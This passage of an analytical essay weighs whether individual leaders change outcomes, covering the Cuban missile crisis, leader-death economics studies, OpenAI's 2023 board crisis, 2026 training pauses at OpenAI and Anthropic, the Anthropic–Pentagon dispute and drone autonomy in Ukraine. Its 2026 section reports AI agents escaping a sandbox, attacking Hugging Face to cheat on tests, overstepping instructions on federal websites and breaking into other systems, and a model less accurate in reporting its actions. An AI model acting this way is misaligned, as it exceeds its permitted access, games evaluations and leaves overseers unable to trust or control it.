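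In the bureaucratic politics model, the outcome depends on who takes part in the decision and how they bargain. Kennedy had publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba and faced congressional elections in November, so doing nothing would have damaged him politically. Robert Kennedy, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the adviser Theodore Sorensen came to favour a blockade and helped to persuade others. The replacement question matters most in this model, because with three different people in those posts, the discussion might have ended in an air strike.

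The models are more useful for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them, and Allison presented his accounts of the crisis as hypotheses. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the logic of all three models and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. Allison revised his book with the historian Philip Zelikow in 1999, but Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* argued that the new edition still didn't explain the crisis.

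### What happens when a leader dies

One crisis can't show how much leaders matter in general. When a leader dies of a heart attack or in a plane crash, the timing is close to random, so economists have used such deaths as natural experiments. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. For 57 leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, they could compare average economic growth in the five years before and after the death.

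Growth always fluctuates, so Jones and Olken tested whether it changed more around these deaths than at other times. Let J be the variance of the change in growth around a leader's death, divided by the variance expected if leaders make no difference. Their model implies

J = 1 + θ²(1 − ρ)T/σ²,

where θ is the effect on annual growth of a leader one standard deviation better than average, ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next, T is the number of years on each side of the death, and σ is the usual yearly variation in growth. They found J = 1.312. With T = 5, σ = 6 percentage points and ρ = 0, this gives a θ of about 1.5 percentage points a year. An economy that grows 1.5 points faster for ten years ends up about 16% larger than it would have been.

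The average change in growth was almost zero, because some countries grew faster after a leader's death and others grew more slowly. China's growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. The effect came from autocracies, where θ was about 2.1 points. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect in democracies.

In 2009 the same two economists published a study of assassination attempts from 1875 to 2004. Whether a bullet kills or narrowly misses is also largely a matter of luck, so they compared countries whose leaders died with countries whose leaders survived. Of 251 serious attempts, 59 succeeded. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt, and the effects on institutions were still visible ten years later. The economists found that assassinations had little effect on the institutions of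 democracies.

It's much harder to say which leaders made the difference. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) estimated the effects on economic growth of 650 leaders who had held office for at least three years. Only about 45 of them (7%) had effects distinguishable from zero. Most leaders serve too briefly for their effects to stand out from ordinary fluctuations in growth, while the effects of very long-serving leaders are hard to separate from those of their countries. Assuming that every leader had no effect would have been more accurate than judging each by average growth during their time in office. Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders matter in general. They also found that autocrats were no more likely than democratic leaders to have an identifiable effect, because growth in autocracies is so erratic.

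Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, tested whether leaders affect economic growth without relying on leaders' deaths. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders since 1876 without changing the length of any leader's term. If leaders didn't matter, the real order should fit the growth record no better than a random one. The real order fitted better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffled versions. The results implied that leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries, again with an effect of about 1.5 percentage points. There was little evidence of an effect in countries that had always been democracies. This doesn't prove that democratic leaders lack influence, since elections might produce leaders of similar quality.

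These studies are only indirectly relevant to the missile crisis of October 1962. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after leaders' natural deaths, but such conflicts are so rare that their sample might have missed a change. Economic growth also depends on millions of people, whereas a president can order an air strike without waiting for them.

### Why these people had so much influence

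Kennedy led a democracy, where the studies found that leaders had little effect on growth, but few of the usual constraints applied to him during the crisis. He could reject his generals' advice without the approval of Congress, which he needed to pass a budget. *Do CEOs actually matter?* (Diamond, 2026) describes a similar pattern in business, where chief executives matter more in industries that give them more discretion.

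The decisions also involved very few people. Kennedy and Khrushchev could each block a settlement. Arkhipov's influence on B-59 was less formal, but he only had to change one captain's mind. No similarly small group controlled the arms race. Thousands of officials, engineers, officers and legislators contributed to it, and someone who blocked one missile programme would have found several others still going.

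The crisis moved too fast for voters, courts or allies to intervene, which increased the influence of the people present. The week of secret discussion also gave Kennedy time to change his mind. But when leaders expected to have only minutes, they handed the decision to commanders in advance. A crisis therefore gives leaders the most influence when it is too fast for institutions to react but slow enough for the leaders to think.

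Finally, a nuclear exchange would have had permanent effects, even if the launch had been unnecessary and every later leader regretted it. In a market, by contrast, a company that makes a bad choice may lose customers, and others can learn from its mistake.

### Weapons that states have given up

Military competition leaves states some room for choice, and they don't adopt every weapon that would give them an advantage. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but more than 60 years later only nine had them. Sweden worked on a bomb but abandoned the effort in the 1960s. South Africa built six and then dismantled them around 1990. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when fighting an enemy that couldn't retaliate in kind.

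Biological weapons are a harder test, because one side cheated. President Richard Nixon ended America's offensive programme in 1969, and three years later the two superpowers signed a treaty banning these weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme. The United States did not restart its programme when it found out, although a simple selection account would predict that it would.

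Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, argued in a 2022 essay that technological restraint is more common than people think. Histories of technology mostly cover what people built. Abandoned projects leave fewer traces, and later observers may assume they failed for technical reasons when people had decided to stop. Judging from the technologies that survive therefore makes them seem more inevitable than they were.

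States may also have given up weapons that weren't very useful to them. Biological weapons are slow and can infect the attacker's own troops, and Nixon still had thousands of nuclear warheads. Japan and West Germany could do without a bomb partly because the United States, which was itself in a nuclear arms race, promised to defend them. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia attacked it in 2014 and again in 2022. Ukraine never had full control of those warheads, but its experience makes nuclear disarmament look less safe to other governments.

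None of these weapons also made money for the companies that gave them up. A government that gives up anthrax loses a military option, whereas one that accepted AI 2040's proposed limits on AI would also give up some economic growth. The closest precedent may be the restrictions on nuclear power that Assadi mentions. Some countries, such as Italy, adopted them after a public vote, and others have since reversed their decisions as energy became more expensive.

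## OpenAI and Anthropic: company decisions to change course, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board had the legal right to do this, but the staff would not obey it, and Altman was reinstated by the Wednesday after his Friday dismissal. Kennedy had been able to refuse an air strike because the generals who wanted one still obeyed him.

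In 2026 OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, decided several times to slow their own work. Nobody overturned those decisions, but their effect is harder to judge.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 a nonprofit board still controlled the company that built and sold its models. The company's rules put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

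Four of the six directors voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. The four were OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four votes were a majority only because three of the board's nine members had left earlier in 2023 and the others hadn't replaced them.

Over the weekend the directors asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former OpenAI researcher, about merging the two companies under his leadership. He declined. On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman to run a new AI research group and offered jobs to any colleagues who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to take Altman back, and of the four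 directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept a seat.

On one reading, competition for staff and capital undid the board's choice. OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff, who could all resign in the same week, and Microsoft was ready to employ them and rich enough to do so. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued the company at $86 billion, and the crisis put that deal at risk. Microsoft owned the computers OpenAI used and had rights to its existing technology. If the directors had refused to reverse their decision, they might have kept control of a nearly empty company while the same researchers rebuilt its models at Microsoft, perhaps within a year.

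On the other reading, a few people handled the dismissal badly. The directors told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement and gave staff almost no reasons. Their first interim chief executive, Mira Murati, soon backed Altman's return. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever called the process rushed, said the board was inexperienced, and admitted that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal in 2024 found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal and that the board had acted without a full inquiry. But the firm was working for a committee of the new board, which had reason to want the matter closed.

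The board's mistakes help to explain why almost everyone opposed it. If the directors had published a documented case against Altman on the first day, perhaps half the staff would have waited to hear more. But the opposition won because of competition. Without Microsoft's offer, the threat by 700 people to resign would have been much less convincing, and the board could have waited for staff to calm down. A better-prepared board might therefore have removed Altman, but it would still have depended on people who could take their work elsewhere.

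The dismissal lasted five days but had some longer-term effects. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a competitor, Safe Superintelligence. The directors had been worried about how OpenAI was run, and their decision helped to add another company to the race.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic had tried to make a similar decision in advance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised that if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, it would pause training until the safeguards were sufficient.

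In February 2026 Anthropic, which was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, dropped this promise. The new policy says Anthropic will delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training while competitors went ahead wouldn't help anyone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It added that tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had been slow to act.

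This is close to what a selection account would predict. A company made a promise that required a sacrifice only in the distant future. It withdrew the promise less than two and a half years later, as the sacrifice came near, and gave its competitors as a reason. But Anthropic slowed down nine months after the withdrawal, which fits a selection account less well.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed down before Anthropic did, after a series of accidents. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it during training. With other agents, it attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on its tests. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for its new Astra models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards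 a model for completing tasks. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, which calls for slower development at that point.

The pause came when OpenAI was behind Anthropic on revenue. In the Chinese-language article *Slamming on the Brakes*, Liu (2026) notes that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter, while Anthropic's passed $11.5 billion, and that some investors were disappointed. OpenAI also accepted new monitoring, which it estimated would need about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. But it resumed part of the work after two weeks, and Altman said that new models would still come soon. A planned reinforcement learning run, which would have been OpenAI's largest, stayed on hold.

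The next halt came in late September. OpenAI stopped training its newest models hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). The company said it expected to pause again as problems arose.

Three days later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at working without help, but Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it did worse on two safety evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised tasks, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

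On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Customers therefore got a new model about two and a half to seven weeks later than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 would have come out. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that, by OpenAI's figures, the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Cancelling GPT-6.1 mattered to anyone its behaviour might have harmed, but it hardly interrupted OpenAI's series of releases.

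### Anthropic's delay

In September, Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that safety work needed time to keep up. On 30 November, he announced what Anthropic itself would do.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted to protect its model weights better and improve alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects.

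Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on the capabilities of later ones.

| Decision | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models for two weeks, and the largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs and tests |
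| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work towards GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | The next large pretraining run, for at least six weeks | Other research and development |
| Anthropic, release pause | General release of new frontier models | Sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | The same research with older models |

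In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a decision-centred account of why these steps matter. He thinks AI's risks depend heavily on "the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. In his view, the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He considers stopping AI development entirely to be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

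But Amodei's plan for influencing other companies, which he calls the "Race to the Top", relies on competition. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, which attracts job candidates. Amodei asks the new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was their reason for choosing Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in it. Alchian described this kind of imitation, but here Amodei is trying to start it deliberately.

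The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a company influences its rivals most when it leads, but its lead also makes them hurry. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that running both races is a bad deal if the safety standards at the "top" are still far too low. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

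### How rivals and investors responded

*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman discussed a voluntary pause alongside rival companies at a staff meeting, days before Amodei's September essay appeared. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), both Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, welcomed the essay's proposal. Karpf objects that Anthropic was already winning the commercial race when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

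On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also published an essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the essay's main proposals as shared safety standards and limits, revised over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A company gives up less by making such proposals than by delaying, because it can support rules for everyone while it waits to see whether they take effect. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also says competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

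*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. Shareholders may have thought better security was worth a six-week delay, or that the delay would cost very little. One morning's trading isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it gives no support to the idea that markets immediately punish any company that slows down.

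Employees were pushing for a slowdown too. In July, 1,386 employees of several frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The threat of resignations had defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. By 2026, a company that ignored its employees' fears risked losing some of them to a more careful rival. Competition for staff can therefore favour caution if enough of the best researchers want it and have a more careful company to join.

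### Why six weeks might become three days

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, tried to estimate how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 5% to 7% of the delay.

The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues, so its researchers can still run experiments, improve their algorithms and train existing models further. When pretraining starts in January, it can use methods six weeks more advanced than November's. On the model's figures, this recovers 39 or 40 of the 42 lost days.

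The estimate is the middle of a wide range of possible outcomes, and Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. The delay would be somewhat longer if Anthropic's capabilities research slowed because more than 100 employees had moved from it to safety work. The figure also measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive, so it leaves out other benefits, such as the chance that six weeks of better security could prevent a theft of the model weights without delaying any capability.

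The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model because it applies to every new system. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation, the wait would delay fully automated AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The delays would add up because each model would start helping to build the next one later.

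Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to calculate the effect on superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The delays were short because researchers could keep using the best model already in service, which was only slightly worse than the new one. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals wouldn't provide the extra year or two he had hoped to gain.

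### The most a leader can gain by stopping

Other companies set a separate limit. Suppose the leading company would reach a dangerous capability on some date, and its closest rival would reach it ℓ days later, where ℓ is the lead. If the leader stops all work for d days, it arrives d days late. The rival keeps its pace and still arrives ℓ days after the original date. The capability then appears on whichever date comes first, so

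delay = the smaller of d and ℓ.

If a company leads by 60 days, stopping completely for six weeks delays the frontier by 42 days. Stopping for a year delays it by only 60 days, because the rival takes the lead after that. A company in second place does not delay the frontier, however long it stops. This explains why, under its February 2026 policy, Anthropic considers a delay only if it leads.

If several companies stop together, ℓ becomes their lead over the first company that refuses. America's lead over China limits how long all American companies can pause. Lifland argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead, and probably an international agreement. Amodei puts more weight on a domestic slowdown.

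A partial pause delays the leader by less than the full length of the pause. If the median estimate for Anthropic's pretraining delay is right, d is effectively 2 or 3 days, and the lead would matter only if a rival were less than that far behind. The delay is so short because Anthropic chose to continue its own research, and it may have made that choice because of rivals.

### When stopping gains more than the lead

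The formula assumes that rivals would progress just as fast without the leader, but followers often learn from the leader's products and publications or hire its staff. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. A follower that depends on such copying will slow down when the leader stops.

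A simple model shows by how much. Let the leader improve by g points a day on some scale of capability. The follower improves by a points a day through its own research, plus k times the gap between them through copying:

follower's progress per day = a + k × gap.

If a is smaller than g, the gap settles where the two improve at the same speed, at (g − a)/k points. The leader covers that distance in (1 − a/g)/k days, which is its lead ℓ. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks and leaves less to copy. The follower then needs ln(g/a)/k days to catch up. Dividing this by the lead gives

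days to catch up ÷ ℓ = ln(g/a)/(1 − a/g),

which is always more than 1.

| Follower's pace without copying, as a share of the leader's | Days to close a 60-day lead |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60 |
| 75% | 69 |
| 50% | 83 |
| 25% | 111 |
| 10% | 154 |

After catching up, the follower has nobody left to copy and improves only at its own slower pace, so the delay keeps growing until the old leader starts again. If Anthropic's rivals depended heavily on its work, a complete stop could delay the frontier by much more than the length of Anthropic's lead. A pause in public releases also leaves followers with less to copy, but if research continues inside the company, it mainly lengthens the lead without slowing the frontier.

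Rivals could also follow Anthropic in slowing down. OpenAI's pauses show that companies sometimes slow down in the same months, but they don't show that one company's slowdown caused the other's. OpenAI stopped training in the summer, before Amodei's first essay, and gave its own accidents as the reason. It would also be evidence for the Race to the Top if a rival that had no accident of its own delayed a model after Anthropic's announcement and said it did so to match Anthropic.

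Regulation might follow as well. A company that tests a waiting period can show legislators that one is workable, and a law could then bind rivals that would never have copied it voluntarily. In September Anthropic agreed to give independent evaluators almost the same access as employees. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later recommended similar steps for the whole industry. That order fits his theory, although the White House was also under several other pressures to recommend such steps. When reporters asked Donald Trump about AI that month, he said America would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

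A pause could also gain less than the formula suggests. If customers and researchers leave for a rival and help it move faster, the lead shrinks during the pause. A chief executive who wants to pause therefore has to guess how rivals will respond, and can't learn much from a pause that delays anything by only three days.

### Would another chief executive have done the same?

Altman and Amodei run companies with different histories, but by late 2026 both had delayed training and called for limits. The summer's accidents put pressure on both. In July, Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during safety tests. OpenAI's pauses look less dependent on who was in charge than Anthropic's, because many executives would stop training after their agents had attacked another company. A leader's own views can matter more when a company delays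 training without a new incident.

Management researchers have tried to measure how much chief executives matter in general. *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?* (Quigley and Hambrick, 2015) divided the variation in American public companies' performance from 1950 to 2009 into parts associated with the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive. The chief executive's part grew substantially over the six decades.

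Markus Fitza had already objected in 2014 that this method attributes the effects of luck to chief executives. Suppose chief executives have no effect and a company's profits vary randomly from year to year with variance σ². The average profit over each chief executive's n years will still vary, with variance σ²/n. A simple calculation would then attribute about 1/n of the total variation to chief executives, or 20% if each stays for five years.

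Fitza concluded that most of the effect in earlier studies could be chance. Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that the effect is much larger than chance when researchers use statistical models designed to account for random variation, but Fitza disputed this. Luck that lasts for several years is especially hard to remove from the estimates, because a chief executive who takes over just before a long boom in demand for AI will look brilliant throughout.

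Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, avoided part of this problem by studying what happened when chief executives in Denmark went into hospital. Profitability fell while they were away, but the absence of other senior managers had no similar effect. Chief executives mattered most in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled staff. AI companies are growing fast and are short of skilled researchers.

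All these studies measure a company's own results. A chief executive might strongly influence profits, or the safety of the company's products, without changing when the industry reaches a given capability. If a rival is a week behind and doesn't depend on copying the company, even the most independent-minded chief executive can change that date by at most a week.

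## Military AI: the Anthropic–Pentagon dispute and drone autonomy in Ukraine

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the American military could use Claude, and by September the military had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work. The dispute is an unusually direct test of the substitution question. The war in Ukraine adds pressure for autonomy that no contract can remove, because a drone that depends on its pilot is of little use once the enemy jams its radio link.

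### What the Pentagon asked for

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system identifies a target, decides that it meets the criteria for attack and launches the weapon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits technically or see how the military used the model.

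In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that legislators had written the surveillance laws before AI changed what surveillance could do. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

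On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that national security depends on it. In AI 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act to save OpenBrain's lead.

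Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. He formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. Anthropic estimated that the penalties could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

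### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it in public and had given it no fair chance to respond first. A senior Pentagon official had undermined the government's case by writing to Amodei, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The judge also noted that Anthropic can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on a military system. But the court accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

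The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on 25 September in a case about the second law, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude from its supply chain. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model, and that these had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. A dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed. In the majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

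The courts gave different weight to similar incidents. The California judge found that one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon before the penalties that Anthropic had no objection to the overseas operation. But the Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable point about dependence, because a general can't plan operations that depend on a tool that might refuse. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

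The appeals judges split 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court rehears the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and contracts, while the California ruling protects Anthropic from the much wider boycott.

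### Who replaced Claude, and on what terms

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). At the end of August, ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the military's general AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). On 11 September the Pentagon expected to have moved all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Replacing Claude therefore took about seven months, during most of which the military could keep using it.

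Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in the competitors' contracts too. OpenAI published parts of its agreement, which allowed use for all lawful purposes but barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei dismissed the safety arrangements in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's staff. OpenAI's weapons limit is weaker than Anthropic's because the Pentagon can loosen it by changing its own policy. Anthropic's refusal may still have made it easier for OpenAI to get any written limits.

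The refusal mainly changed who supplied the military's models, and there is little sign that it took a capability away. A spokesman said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human involvement. If that was true, the Pentagon gave up nothing it was about to do, and even if it was false, the Pentagon now has suppliers whose contracts defer to the government's reading of the law.

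The replacement question is easier to answer here than in most cases, because several companies faced the same demand and Anthropic's leaders chose differently from the others. Their choice affected Anthropic a great deal but hardly affected the military, since the Pentagon could buy similar models elsewhere. A company with a large technical lead would have a stronger position. Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and in April, while the dispute was in court, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

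A single official's decision also started the dispute. The Pentagon had worked within Anthropic's limits for about two years and praised the results, so another defence secretary might have left the limits in place. Hegseth's decision had force because suppliers were competing. If only one company had been able to supply such models, he would have had to bargain. The penalties have also made refusal riskier for the next company, although Anthropic survived them well. Its revenue exceeded OpenAI's in the second quarter, after the California court had suspended the widest penalties.

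### Drones that lose contact with their pilots

The drones used in Ukraine work without Claude or any other large language model. Their guidance software recognises shapes in a camera image and runs on small, cheap chips. All the leading AI companies could therefore have refused the Pentagon's clause without slowing the development of drone autonomy in Ukraine.

Most of these drones are small craft that a pilot steers by watching a live video feed. Both armies jam the radio signals that carry the video and the pilot's commands. In February 2025 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's drones of this type failed to reach their targets. Jamming was a major cause, along with weather, technical faults and pilot error.

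With terminal guidance, the pilot selects a target on the screen and software steers the drone over the last stretch, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the rate of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. A simple calculation shows how strong an incentive even a smaller gain would create. The cost of each successful strike is

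price of a drone ÷ share of drones that hit.

If guidance raises the share from 30% to 60%, it saves money as long as it less than doubles the drone's price. An army that can't replace its pilots quickly has another reason to want guidance.

Despite this incentive, only about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024, or about 0.5%, were AI-guided. In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year under a Pentagon contract. That was enough for only 0.7% of the roughly 4.5 million piloted attack drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, though other companies also sold guidance systems. Either the best success rates came from favourable conditions, or manufacturers couldn't yet make reliable guidance in large numbers. Both are plausible, since cheap cameras struggle with darkness, smoke and camouflage.

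Armies also found a way around jamming that keeps the pilot in control. Some drones unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, and nobody can jam the signal inside it. Russia began using these drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukraine soon copied them. The cable adds weight and can snag, but the pilot can steer until impact. Jamming therefore gives an advantage to any drone that can work without radio, whether through greater autonomy or other means such as a cable.

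Companies often advertise more autonomy in their drones than soldiers use. The Ukrainian developer of the Saker Scout drone told *New Scientist* in October 2023 that the drone had attacked targets without human oversight on a small scale. Nobody has shown publicly that this became routine. Small groups of drones that coordinate with each other are better documented. In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with three drones. The drones coordinated the timing of their strikes with each other, but a person authorised the attack.

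| Function | Evidence of use by late 2025 | What people still decided |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance over the last stretch | In regular use, with orders in the tens of thousands | Which target to attack |
| Coordination within a small group | More than 100 uses by one unit | The target area and whether to attack |
| Finding and attacking targets alone | A developer's report of small-scale use | The search area and the kinds of target, in advance |

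Even with the first function in the table, a pilot who loses the link can no longer call off the attack if a civilian appears or the target turns out to be a friendly vehicle. Eisenhower's advance authority for nuclear commanders also dealt with the danger of losing contact by moving the human decision earlier. On the battlefield, the decision may come only a few seconds before the attack. If drones begin to search an area for an hour before they attack, the human decision will be much less informed.

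Any commander on either side would face the same jamming, and each army would have reason to adopt guidance software even if the other refused it. This is a good example of competitive selection, but so far it has mostly favoured limited delegation.

### Does rivalry between states speed up adoption?

Ukraine is an extreme case, since the competitors are at war. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested whether rivalry also speeds up the adoption of technology more generally, including in peacetime. They measured the yearly growth in use per person of 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008.

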